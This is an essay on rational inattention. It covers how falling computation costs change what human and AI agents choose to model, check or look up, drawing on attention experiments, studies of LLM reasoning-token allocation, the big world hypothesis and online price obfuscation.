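These results describe what an agent must know if it is competent, but none of them includes a cost of computation. An agent that has to spend computation to gain knowledge can decide that some kinds of competence aren't worth it. So the results don't show that rational inattention must fade as agents take on broader goals and longer tasks.

Suppose an agent learns a 50% probability by observing independent trials. Reducing the typical error to 7.5 percentage points, the largest error the theorem allows at a depth of 101, takes about 45 observations. Reducing it to 0.75 points, for a depth of 10,001, takes about 4,500. At one cent per observation, the cost rises from 45 cents to $45. If success at the longer tasks is worth only $10, the agent should not attempt them, and the theorem does not require it to learn the probability so precisely. If observations become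 ten times cheaper, the cost falls to $4.50, and the agent has reason to take on the longer tasks and improve its model. Longer tasks require better models, but the price of learning still affects which tasks are worth taking on.

Theorems of this kind also cannot show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test, as Nayebi notes. In the result of Richens and colleagues, the agent models every transition because the tasks in the proof test every one. The proof also fixes the list of states in advance, so a warehouse robot whose states record only where the boxes are can have a perfect world model in this sense without knowing what is in them. Researchers who build world models accept this kind of incompleteness. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

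Broader goals give an agent a strong reason to model more, because a single fact can matter to many of them. Suppose 5 cents depends on next month's weather in each of 100 decisions, so 5 dollars depends on it in total. An agent that ignores any fact with less than 1 dollar at stake would ignore the weather if it made only one of these decisions, but would study it if it made all 100. A fact that affects only one minor decision would stay below the cutoff. So I expect that as an agent's goals broaden, general facts will become worth modeling well before most particular ones.

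### Looking things up

Wentworth's theorem applies only when the agent can't go back to the data. The owner who reads the customer's file in the morning doesn't have to remember it if the file can be read again in the afternoon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can often look at the world instead of storing a description of it.

Whether an agent should memorize a fact or look it up depends on how often it needs the fact. Suppose a shop owner can memorize a file for 5 dollars' worth of time, or look it up in a drawer for 2 dollars' worth each time. Memorizing it is worthwhile only if the owner expects to need it at least three times. If both costs fall tenfold, the threshold is still three, so the owner has no reason to memorize more files unless a busier shop means using them more often. If only lookups get cheaper, the owner should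 memorize fewer files and will still make better decisions. An agent's stored model can therefore become less complete while the agent loses less through ignorance.

Looking works best for facts about the present. A robot can see where a cup is, but it can't see whether the cup would break if it fell. To find that out, it needs a model, a record of similar cases or a cup it can risk breaking. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that must succeed at the first attempt, perhaps because failure would kill it, needs its world model beforehand. An agent that can learn as it goes needs less preparation, but it can learn only as fast as it sees the results of its actions, and faster computers don't shorten delays such as the wait for a customer to pay.

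An agent also needs some knowledge to look things up. The owner has to know that the file exists, where it is and what a missed payment suggests about the future. In the terms of Richens and colleagues, opening the drawer is another action whose results the agent must be able to predict. The owner can then replace a great many facts about customers with a few facts about the filing system, but only for questions the owner thinks to ask.

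## Do higher stakes lead people and AI models to look harder?

In theory, raising the stakes fivefold has the same effect on attention as cutting the cost of thinking to a fifth. In experiments, people look only a little harder when more money depends on the answer, and the extra effort often doesn't make them more accurate. AI models reason for longer when a question is harder, but how much the answer is worth seems to have little effect on how long they reason.

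### Counting balls for money

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) showed students screens of 100 red and blue balls. On each screen, either 49 or 51 balls were red, with equal odds, and students chose between one action that paid if 49 were red and another that paid if 51 were. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could choose correctly every time. A correct choice earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point was a 1% chance of winning $40. Each of the 52 students saw 50 screens at every reward level.

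The students were right 67% of the time when a correct choice earned 5 points, 71% at 40 points, about 72% at 70 points and 75% at 95 points. So they were more attentive when the reward was higher, which they couldn't have been if each had a fixed amount of attention for every question.

However, accuracy rose far less than the entropy cost implies. Under that cost, the odds of a correct choice are e^(x/λ) for a reward of x points. An accuracy of 67%, or odds of about two to one, gives a λ of about 7 points per nat. Accuracy should then be 99.7% at 40 points and almost 100% at 95. The actual accuracy at 95 points was 75%, which implies a λ of about 86. Averages can distort this comparison because they combine students who hardly looked with a few who counted every ball. But when Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons between one student's results at two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly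 less than predicted in 66 of them and significantly more in only 8.

The rewards were also small enough that many people would not count 100 balls to earn them. Only one of a student's 200 choices counted for payment, so a correct choice was worth an average of 19 cents at the highest level and one cent at the lowest.

Making thinking easier by some factor has the same effect on attention as raising the stakes by that factor, whether or not attention has an entropy cost. If the students were weighing effort against reward, making the balls 19 times easier to count would also have raised their accuracy only from 67% to 75%. Making thinking easier may therefore increase attention much less than the entropy formula suggests.

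In another experiment, Dean and Neligh raised the stakes by adding an option. At first, 28 students chose between a guaranteed 50 points and a gamble that paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. When there were 51, and the gamble was the better choice, they took it only 28% of the time. The researchers then added a third option that paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. The students now had good reason to find out how many there were, and when there were 51 they took the original gamble 56% of the time. Matějka and McKay had predicted this effect.

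### A month's income for the right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) used much larger rewards in *Cognitive Biases*. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, and offered some a $1.30 bonus for a correct answer and others $130, more than the typical student's monthly income.

In one set of problems, the Cognitive Reflection Test, the answer that seems obvious is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10. Other problems tested whether students used base rates. If 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't, a woman who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having cancer. Most people's estimates are much too high. In the Wason task, students chose which cards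 to turn over to check whether a rule held. The researchers gave both the base-rate problems and the Wason task in an abstract form and a more familiar one.

| Problem | Time per question, $1.30 bonus (seconds) | Time, $130 bonus (seconds) | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Correct, $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
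| Base rates, familiar | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Wason task, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Wason task, familiar | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

The hundredfold bonus raised the time students spent by 39% on average across the tasks, including one where they estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. The irrelevant number influenced their estimates just as much at either bonus. Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 4 percentage points on the abstract problems, but gains of up to 18 points remain possible on the familiar ones.

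Students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Enke and colleagues conclude that most of these errors come from not knowing how to approach the problem, and they see the results as evidence against rational inattention as an explanation for such biases. A student who has never learned how to combine a base rate with a test result may not work it out in ten minutes, however large the bonus. When counting balls, by contrast, every student knows a method that works and only has to decide whether to use it.

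Overconfidence may also have limited the effect of the bonus. Students rated their confidence in their answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although most of the answers were wrong. An agent that sees only a 1% chance of a mistake will value checking a $130 answer at no more than $1.30, even if the real chance is 60%, so raising the stakes gives it little more reason to check.

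### Inflation gets noticed at about 4%

Outside the laboratory, people seem to follow inflation more closely when it is high. In *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges*, Pfäuti (2024) used surveys of Americans from 1978 to 2024 to measure attention by how much people changed their inflation forecasts after a surprise. When inflation was one percentage point higher than they had expected, they raised their forecasts by 0.18 points if inflation was below about 4% a year and by 0.35 points if it was above that. A sudden change at a threshold fitted the data better than a gradual one.

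The threshold varies with the country and the measure. Pfäuti cites an estimate of 3.55% for the United States, based on Google searches. Hubert, writing for the Banque de France, puts it at about 2.5% in France, based on tweets and newspaper articles. Above the threshold, attention in France rose steeply with each further point of inflation, whereas Pfäuti found no further rise. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since people can talk about inflation much more without relying more on the latest figures in their forecasts.

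The threshold resembles the cutoff in the five-product model, but inflation doesn't isolate the effect of stakes. High inflation makes prices less predictable, so an unexamined guess does more harm. It also gets more news coverage, which makes it easier to follow. Pfäuti finds evidence for both effects, and finds that people also expect high inflation to last longer, which makes the latest figure a better guide to the future. In *Attention to the Macroeconomy*, Link, Peichl and colleagues (2025) surveyed households and firms during a large inflation shock and also found support for several predictions of rational attention.

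When inflation falls back below the threshold, people pay less attention to it again. They then lower their forecasts only slowly, and keep expecting too much inflation for some time. An agent can therefore stop paying attention to something it once followed, and be left with an outdated belief.

### AI models respond to difficulty more than value

An AI model's effort is easy to measure by counting the tokens it writes. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, models wrote more when a puzzle had more variables and when its rule was harder to find by elimination. But every answer was worth the same, so the experiment didn't test whether higher stakes make models work harder.

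Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) varied the value of answers in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*. They gave seven Qwen and DeepSeek models mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions and a single limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. They showed the models how many points each question was worth and told them to maximize the total score. The models could skip questions or take them in any order. In one version, the researchers assigned each question between 1 and 15 points at random, so that the points were unrelated to difficulty.

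The table shows the correlation between the number of tokens a model used on a question and three features of that question. A correlation of 1 means tokens always rise with the feature, and 0 means no relationship.

| Questions in the exam | Later position in the exam | Difficulty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

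The models mostly worked through the questions in order and put less effort into the later ones. They put more effort into hard questions, but this effect weakened in longer exams. Fan and colleagues infer that a model keeps going once it is in the middle of a hard question, and doesn't allocate extra effort to it beforehand.

The models also chose poorly which questions to attempt. In one set of 10-question exams, the questions they seriously attempted matched the ones worth the most points per token no better than a random selection would have. They used about a third of their tokens on questions that the same model had failed to answer with up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. In 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower, by an average of 5 percentage points, than when they received each question separately with an equal share of the budget. Poor allocation may not explain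 the whole difference, because having many questions in one prompt may also have confused them.

When told to plan how to use their tokens, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the questions worth more points. With 20 questions, the five smaller models seriously attempted 54% instead of 40%, while the correlation between the tokens spent on a question and its points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The researchers found similar behavior on programming questions. They did not test any models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the most capable models of late 2026 may allocate their effort better.

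### Whether to look something up

An agent can also take into account how much reward it loses by checking. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B factual questions, which it could answer from memory or after looking up a text. A correct answer earned the full reward if it came from memory and a fraction γ of it if it came after a lookup. If the model has a 30% chance of being right from memory and a 58% chance after a lookup, it should look up the text only when 0.58γ is at least 0.30, so γ must be at least about 0.52.

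Without extended reasoning, the model looked up 98% of the answers, regardless of the cost. With reasoning, it looked up 61% but still responded only weakly to the cost. It tended to answer from memory when it could produce a plausible answer and to look the answer up otherwise.

In a programming task, the model had to read a data file of unknown format. It could test its assumptions about the format first or just run its code and see whether it worked. The researchers varied the penalty for testing relative to the penalty for running the code. The model tested first whatever the relative penalties, even after training with a reward that fell with each test and each run. Training raised its average reward but did not teach it to base its choice on the penalties.

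The model's behavior improved when the researchers gave it probabilities. For the programming task, these came from a small separate model that predicted the format from the file's name. With them, Qwen3-8B ran its code first more often when failed runs carried a small penalty. For the factual questions, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was and adjusted that confidence using its past accuracy. This reduced the average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. In a simpler game about finding a prize in one of three boxes, the model, when given the probabilities, followed the best strategy 94% of the time if it could reason but only 20% of the time if it could not.

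So even a small model can weigh a tradeoff when it has the numbers, but it often lacks a good estimate of its own chance of being wrong, much like the confident students in Nairobi. After training, the average reward rose only modestly on the more realistic tasks, from 0.283 to 0.293 on the factual questions and from 0.259 to 0.268 on the programming task.

### Reacting to stakes without checking more

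AI models do react to descriptions of stakes in other ways. *ContextAdapt* (2026) compares how models behave in high-stakes and low-stakes professional situations. In 43 of 144 combinations of model, profession and value, the share of appropriate responses differed by more than 20 percentage points, and in 38 of those it was higher when the stakes were high. In medicine, several models reliably disclosed information when leaving it out would have serious consequences, but often left it out when the consequences seemed minor. The experiment did not measure how thoroughly the models examined anything.

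Models' reactions to amounts of money or points are more erratic. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), researchers multiplied all the payoffs in a game by the same number. This only changed the units, but it moved one model's rate of cooperation by as much as 64 percentage points, and the five models often moved in opposite directions. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), researchers scored how consistently a Qwen model chose between hypothetical gambles, with 1 as the maximum. The score was 0.93 with stakes ten times the original, 0.90 with a hundred times and 0.80 with a thousand times. An agent that thought harder about larger sums would have become more consistent. The score may have fallen because larger numbers made the arithmetic harder.

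### Whose loss is it?

A user's loss lowers a model's reward only if developers design the training that way. Suppose they train a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty c for each token. The model then learns to stop when another token would raise its chance of being right by less than c. A user who gains S dollars from a correct answer and pays p dollars per token would want the model to stop when that increase falls below p/S.

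If tokens cost one cent per thousand, a user with one dollar at stake should let the model continue until another thousand tokens add less than one percentage point to its accuracy. With $1,000 at stake, the user should let it continue until they add less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A model trained with a single penalty stops at the same point for both users. Training still rewards it for thinking longer about hard questions, because difficulty affects its chance of earning the reward, whereas the user's stakes don't. This may explain why models in the exam experiment responded more to difficulty than to points, at least in the shorter exams.

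Developers could instead train a model on tasks where some mistakes are much more serious than others, and reward it accordingly. But the programming task in *Calibrate-Then-Act* suggests that including penalties in the reward doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to weigh them. It might just learn one habit that works fairly well on average.

### Who decides how long a model thinks

Many AI companies let customers choose a level of reasoning effort, such as low or high. Customers know the stakes, so they can use this setting to match effort to them directly. But *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that companies don't always disclose how the setting works, and that their published training methods don't guarantee that a higher setting will give a better answer to any particular question. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), changing the setting made almost no difference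 to how much two models wrote about arithmetic problems and only a modest difference on logic problems. The setting seems to have worked mainly as an upper limit, while training determined how the models divided their effort between questions.

Customers who don't choose a level get the developer's default. In early 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, said that the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* A few weeks later, with computation in short supply, heavy users complained that they were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. The article doesn't establish that the shortage led to the lower default. But a programmer who kept the default could get less reasoning than before on the same code, even though the stakes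 hadn't changed, and parts of the code could go unexamined without the programmer or the model having judged them unimportant.

A single default can be sensible on average and still be wrong for the most important requests. Suppose an extra check costs 10 cents. Across 1,000 requests, it would prevent a 2-cent loss on each of 999 and a $50 loss on the other. Checking all of them costs $100 and saves about $70, so a developer who has to choose one setting for everyone leaves the check off. Checking only the important request would cost 10 cents and save $50. Cheaper computation gives this developer reason to turn the check on for everyone, including the user with $50 at stake, only once the check costs less than about 7 cents, the average loss it prevents per request.

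This assumes that the developer cares about users' losses as much as its own costs. With a flat monthly subscription, the developer pays for extra reasoning while the user bears most of the loss from a mistake, so the developer has an incentive to limit reasoning. When customers pay by the token, the developer can profit from extra reasoning even when it doesn't help. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* notes that customers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see, so they can't check whether the reasoning was worth buying. Competition limits both problems, since customers can leave a company that charges too much or whose models make serious mistakes.

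### Putting a model in charge of something important

Suppose a hospital that uses a model to draft letters starts using it to check drug doses too, where a mistake can do far more harm. The model will examine doses more carefully only if it can detect that they matter more, has learned to respond to that, and has enough computation left to do so. It also needs a reasonable estimate of when it might be wrong and a reliable way to check. A model that always checks in the same unreliable way will be no safer with more computation, just as the students who spent longer on base rates still got them wrong.

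The hospital can weigh the costs and benefits itself and give the model a procedure to follow, rather than rely on the model's judgment. It can select a higher level of effort for doses than for letters, give each dose a separate budget so that the first few don't use up all the tokens, and require the model to look up every drug in a reference work. The exam experiment suggests that separate budgets would help when there are many cases.

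Such rules cover only the questions that someone at the hospital has thought of. A procedure that compares each dose with the patient's recorded weight may never check whether a nurse entered that weight in pounds or kilograms. An agent that allocated its own attention well would check the units once it noticed how much depended on them. Unless the hospital or the model does this, the units go unchecked, even if checking them would cost a fraction of a cent in computation and a patient's life depends on it.

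## Does the world to be modeled grow along with the agents?

The shop owner had the same five products to consider as thinking took less effort, so the owner eventually studied every product with money at stake. An agent that keeps getting more things to consider may never catch up. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), consider this the normal case.

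Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton's big world hypothesis holds that in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It can't perceive everything around it or store the best action for every situation, so it has to make good decisions with a limited understanding. Javed presented the idea at a seminar in March 2023 (Amii, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed*, 2023) and published it with Sutton in 2024. The two have since founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that never stop learning, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They therefore have a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the hypothesis.

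### Sharper sensors and cleverer neighbors

Few people would deny that the world is too big for today's agents, but the claim that it will stay too big as computation grows exponentially is controversial. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, gives Javed and Sutton's two reasons for this claim. First, more computation lets agents sense the world in finer detail, which gives them more to explain. According to the thesis, smartphone cameras can now generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Second, more computation makes the other agents in the world more complex. A random player is a fair model of a beginner at Go, who plays almost at random, but simulating a game against DeepMind's AlphaZero requires a full model of how AlphaZero chooses its moves.

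Finer sensors give an agent more data to ignore, but they don't by themselves make it worse off. If a shop owner installs a camera with 100 times as many pixels, it will record the pattern on every customer's shoelaces. The owner can ignore the shoelaces and use the picture as before, even though a larger share of the data now goes unexamined.

Other agents are a more serious problem because their actions can change the owner's payoff, and they grow with the same technology. Suppose ten rival firms each use an AI model with a trillion parameters. Each model could hold at most one complete copy of a rival, with no room left for anything else. The same limit applies if all ten models become ten times larger. But if the firms all use the same model, each can predict the others by running its own copy on their inputs, provided it knows those inputs.

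An agent also doesn't always need to predict a clever opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against anyone. This player won't do worse as opponents improve, though they also can't exploit a weak one. Few real situations have such a simple safe strategy.

### An agent that is part of its world

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent must always be smaller than its world because it is inside that world. They start with a world that can carry out any computation and in which every location follows the same local rule. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next color depends only on its current color and those of its eight neighbors. These rules are enough to build a working computer out of cells.

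An agent in such a world is a finite patch of cells. Some cells receive input, some produce output, and the rest hold the agent's internal state, which includes everything it has learned. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the outside can affect the internal state only through the input cells, the agent is in the same position as an ordinary learning agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

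An agent with ten internal black-or-white cells has 1,024 possible states. Without new input, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from then on, so it can't produce any pattern with a longer period. An eleventh cell doubles the number of states, but the number stays finite, while the world around the agent has no such limit. However large the agent is, there are some behaviors it can't produce.

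This part of the argument doesn't depend on the agent's goals. But it doesn't show that the agent loses anything, because a thermostat made of a few cells could do its job perfectly in an infinite world.

### Why the agent must keep learning

To get a result about learning, Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent a particular goal, which they call interactivity. They define it using algorithmic complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence:

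interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior, given past behavior).

An agent scores almost nothing if it always outputs zero, because its future is simple, or if it outputs coin flips, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behavior that is complex but follows from what came before. If C is the agent's capacity, the best score it can reach lies between αC and C, apart from constants, for some α below 1. A larger agent can therefore always score higher, and no agent can reach the highest possible score.

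They also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. Here the choice of goal does most of the work. In the version for learning agents, the agent predicts its own future inputs and outputs with two copies of a predictor, one that stays frozen and one that keeps learning. Its score is the sum of

(error of the frozen copy)² − (error of the learning copy)²

over the coming steps. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero by definition. If the agent instead stops changing how it acts, its behavior settles into a pattern that the predictor can learn completely, and further learning then gains nothing.

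The original definition is less demanding than it looks. An agent that stores a random sequence of 1,000 bits and recites it forever scores about 1,000 bits, because the sequence is complex and anyone who has heard it once can predict the repetitions. Under the theorem, this agent is still learning, since its internal state changes as it keeps its place in the sequence, but it finds out nothing new about the world.

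An agent that wants to sell umbrellas has no reason to maximize interactivity. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behavior that requires no more than that level, including behavior that earns ordinary rewards, but they present this as a philosophical thesis and don't prove it. Whether an agent with ordinary goals should keep learning depends on whether the world keeps changing in ways that affect its payoff.

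Their experiment had no outside world. At each step, an agent saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chose its next action. A simple linear predictor tried to learn the pattern. The agent planned ten steps ahead and adjusted its behavior to raise its interactivity. The researchers compared deep linear and nonlinear networks for choosing the actions. A deep linear network has several layers but can only scale and add its inputs. A nonlinear network also sets negative values to zero between layers, so it can represent far more complicated functions.

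The linear network maintained its score. Its actions formed slowly changing waves, which the predictor could follow only by continually updating itself. The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Widening the linear network helped a little, and deepening it helped a lot. The result suggests that a network that can represent more won't necessarily be able to keep learning. But Lewandowski and colleagues caution that possible instability in their training method, which in effect stacked up to 40 layers, may explain part of the difference. The experiment tests learning methods, so it provides no evidence about how fast the real world outgrows its agents.

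### A few regularities may be enough

The opposing view is that the world has a compact underlying structure and that large models are finding it. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the platonic representation hypothesis. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* recounts, they observed that as vision and language models grow, their internal representations become more alike, even when the models learn from different kinds of data. They offered three reasons. First, fewer models can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so models that solve more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Second, larger models can represent more functions, so the best function is more likely to be among them. Third, neural networks tend to find simple explanations of their data, and this tendency strengthens as they grow.

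The first explanation fits the earlier result that only one model is adequate for a planning agent with enough varied goals and actions. But similar models are not necessarily accurate. Models trained on much the same text and pictures could come to share the mistakes in that data, and their agreement would not be evidence about anything the data leave out.

Suppose the hypothesis is nevertheless right about the regularities. An agent could then leave almost everything unmodeled at little cost. Consider a shop where demand for each product has a variance of 1, and a squared error of 1 costs one dollar. The weather, which affects all products equally, accounts for 0.9 of the variance, and the remaining 0.1 is peculiar to each product. The owner studies anything with more than one dollar at stake:

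| Products | Independent matters | Matters studied | Share of matters ignored | Loss as a share of everything at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% | 10% |

In both shops, the owner studies only the common movement, which is essentially the weather. The owner of the larger shop leaves far more unmodeled but loses a smaller share of what is at stake, because one fact helps with a thousand orders.

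However, a simple law can still take a lot of computation to apply. The rule of the Game of Life fits in a few sentences, yet agents within the game are always too small to model it fully. Working out the color of one cell ten steps ahead takes 1,330 applications of the rule, and 100 steps ahead takes about 1.3 million. A thousandfold fall in the price of computation therefore lets an agent look only about ten times as far ahead, unless the pattern happens to allow a shortcut. To look 100 steps ahead, the agent would also need to know the current colors of 40,401 cells, which it can't learn from the rule.

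So the two hypotheses are compatible, because large models may be converging on the general laws while the details remain out of reach. According to the thesis, the world should stay big in the short run and will probably get smaller in the long run, though how small is an open question.

### Sellers who don't want to be compared

Agents leave most details of nature out of their models because those details are numerous and small, but other agents who benefit from someone's ignorance can hide exactly the details that matter.

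Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied a market where searching had become very easy. The website Pricewatch listed computer parts from dozens of small retailers, cheapest first. From May 2000 to May 2001, the researchers recorded the prices of four types of memory module every hour and obtained sales and cost data from a firm that ran two of the shops.

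For the cheapest modules, the search engine worked almost as economists had hoped. A 1% increase in price reduced a shop's sales by roughly 17–33%, depending on the type of module. For one common type, a shop that fell from first to seventh on the list lost 83% of its sales, even though the first and twelfth prices differed by only about $7.

Sellers responded by making the listed price less informative. Some advertised a module for $1 and charged $40 for shipping. When Pricewatch capped standard shipping fees at $11, one company gave such orders low priority and warned that they might take two weeks to arrive. Other sellers offered no warranty, or kept 20% of the price when a customer returned a product. On a few sites, the researchers never found the price that Pricewatch had listed. The most popular method was to advertise a poor module at a very low price and then persuade visitors to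 upgrade. One shop preselected several extras that customers had to untick one by one.

Even careful shoppers had incomplete information about prices. The firm's two shops sold identical products, yet which shop ranked higher for the cheapest module influenced where customers bought a better one about as much as the better module's price did. A customer who knew all the prices would have ignored that ranking.

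The table compares the firm's markups, as a share of the sale price, with the markups a standard pricing rule predicts from how strongly customers responded to prices.

| Module | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality | All | Predicted by the standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 MB, slower | −0.7% | 17.3% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| 128 MB, faster | −2.5% | 15.6% | 26.9% | 11.5% | 3.6% |
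| 256 MB, slower | 4.3% | 16.2% | 24.3% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| 256 MB, faster | 2.9% | 19.9% | 24.9% | 15.8% | 4.7% |

Customers' ignorance doesn't explain the whole gap. A low price mostly attracts people who won't pay for an upgrade. When one of the firm's shops was first on the list for 256 MB modules, 63% of the modules it sold were the lowest quality, compared with 35% when it was tenth. Sellers therefore gain less from cutting prices, and would even if customers guessed every price correctly. Ellison and Ellison calculate that this effect alone would raise markups to between 8% and 13%, close to the actual figures. They can't tell how much more price-sensitive customers would have been without the obfuscation. Nor did they compare these markups with markups before Pricewatch, so customers may still have been better off than when they had to phone around.

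An honest seller could not easily stay out of this, because a decent module at a fair price would have appeared behind dozens of cheaper offers. Ellison and Wolitzky's *A Search Cost Model of Obfuscation* shows in theory that sellers can profit from wasting shoppers' time even when the shoppers are rational. If each minute of searching is more tiresome than the last, someone who has already spent ten minutes finding one price is less willing to look for another.

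### Cheaper reading and cheaper writing

AI could make it cheaper both to find information and to hide it. Suppose a contract may contain a clause that would cost a buyer $2, and reading a page takes 10 cents' worth of effort. The buyer reads the whole contract if it has fewer than 20 pages, so a seller who wants the clause to go unnoticed writes 21. If an AI model reads a page for a tenth of a cent, the seller needs just over 2,000 pages. That would be impractical for a human writer, but the seller has an AI model too. If writing a page gets cheaper as fast as reading one, hiding the clause costs the seller no more than before. The buyer's model now reads a hundred times as many pages in other contracts, but this clause still goes unread.

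But the buyer can avoid the clause without reading 2,000 pages, because a contract that long for a minor purchase is suspicious in itself and the buyer can walk away. A platform can also set a rule for everyone, as Pricewatch did when it capped shipping fees and later ranked offers by their price including shipping. After that change, shoppers who wanted ordinary delivery no longer had to investigate shipping fees. These remedies work if buyers can go to other sellers, or if someone has the power to set rules.

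### More to read than anyone can check

Cheap writing can also hide useful information without anyone intending it. In *Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026), an agent screens K documents quickly and then verifies at most B of them carefully, for instance by repeating an experiment. A fraction p of the documents is informative. The quick look provides J bits of information about whether a document is one of these. You proves that the share of verified documents that turn out to be informative is at most

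p + √((ln 2 / 2) × JK/B).

Without screening, the share would be p. Screening 100 times as many documents raises the second term tenfold, until the share approaches 100%. An agent can achieve this growth by verifying the documents with the highest scores, as long as it verifies a fixed fraction of the documents and each score is only a weak hint.

If the agent can verify only a tiny fraction of documents, the benefit of screening depends on how far the best ones stand out. When the agent goes from screening 100 documents for each one it verifies to screening 10,000, the benefit rises by only about half if the scores follow a bell curve. If extremely high scores are more common (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 4), it rises about fourfold.

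The theorem takes the share of informative documents as given, but cheap writing can lower it. Suppose informative and useless articles both have scores that follow bell curves, with the informative ones a standard deviation higher on average. A reader verifies the 100 articles with the highest scores:

| Articles screened | Informative articles among them | Informative articles among the 100 verified |
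|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.3 |

In each of the last two rows, the reader screens a hundred times as many articles as in the first and leaves 99.99% of them unverified instead of 99%. The reader finds almost three times as many informative articles when the new ones are as good as the old ones, but usually finds none when the new ones are all useless, even though the original 100 are still there.

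You's analysis assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the reader, but acknowledges that real writers may imitate the features that a quick look picks up. If the imitation were perfect, screening would be worthless. The analysis also treats the number of careful checks as fixed. Cheaper computation can increase that number where a computer can do the checking, as with a formal mathematical proof, but much less where someone has to repeat an experiment. One check can also serve many readers if the result is public.

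### When an agent knows more and ignores a larger share

Suppose the number of matters an agent could examine grows by a factor of g. If the new matters are like the old ones and the agent can buy computation at a falling price, it examines a growing share of the total, however large g is. The ignored share rises only if the new matters are less important or harder to examine than the old ones, or if the agent's budget grows too slowly. Even then, the agent examines more matters than before if the share it examines falls by less than a factor of g.

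For example, suppose the shop owner examines 100 out of 1,000 matters. Finer sensors and a larger market then raise the total to 100,000, so g is 100, and the owner examines 1,000 of them. The owner now examines ten times as many matters as before, but the share examined has fallen from 10% to 1%.

The owner's loss from ignoring matters depends on how much is at stake in them. If each of the 900 matters the owner used to ignore had 10 cents at stake, the loss was $90. If each of the 99,000 the owner ignores now has a hundredth of a cent at stake, the loss has fallen to $9.90. But if sellers have hidden a one-dollar clause in each of 1,000 of them, the loss has risen to about $1,010.

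## What stayed inaccurate when information became cheap for markets and firms?

Sending a trillion bits of data cost $150,000 in 1970 and 17 cents around the turn of the millennium, according to figures in Dugast and Foucault's *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (2017). Investors and managers had good reason to use the cheaper information, because better forecasts earn them money. Their forecasts improved on average, but mostly for large companies and the near future, and forecasts of earnings several years ahead got worse.

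### What investors know about a company

If two companies look alike on paper and the one with the higher share price goes on to earn more, investors probably knew something. Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, use this idea to estimate how much investors know. They first measure price informativeness, which is how much higher a company's earnings are three years later when its price is one standard deviation higher. But prices can predict earnings better for reasons other than investors' knowledge, for example because a company's profits have become steadier. A model of trading lets the researchers separate these influences:

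price informativeness = volatility × growth × data.

Volatility compares the size of earnings surprises with the size of price movements. Growth measures how far a surprise carries over into later earnings. Data is the share of the uncertainty about a company's earnings that the average investor has removed, or 1 − d/s in the notation of the five-product model. The other three quantities can be estimated from prices and accounts, and data can then be calculated by division. For small, fast-growing companies in the 1970s, data is 0.003/(0.008 × 4.56), or about 8%.

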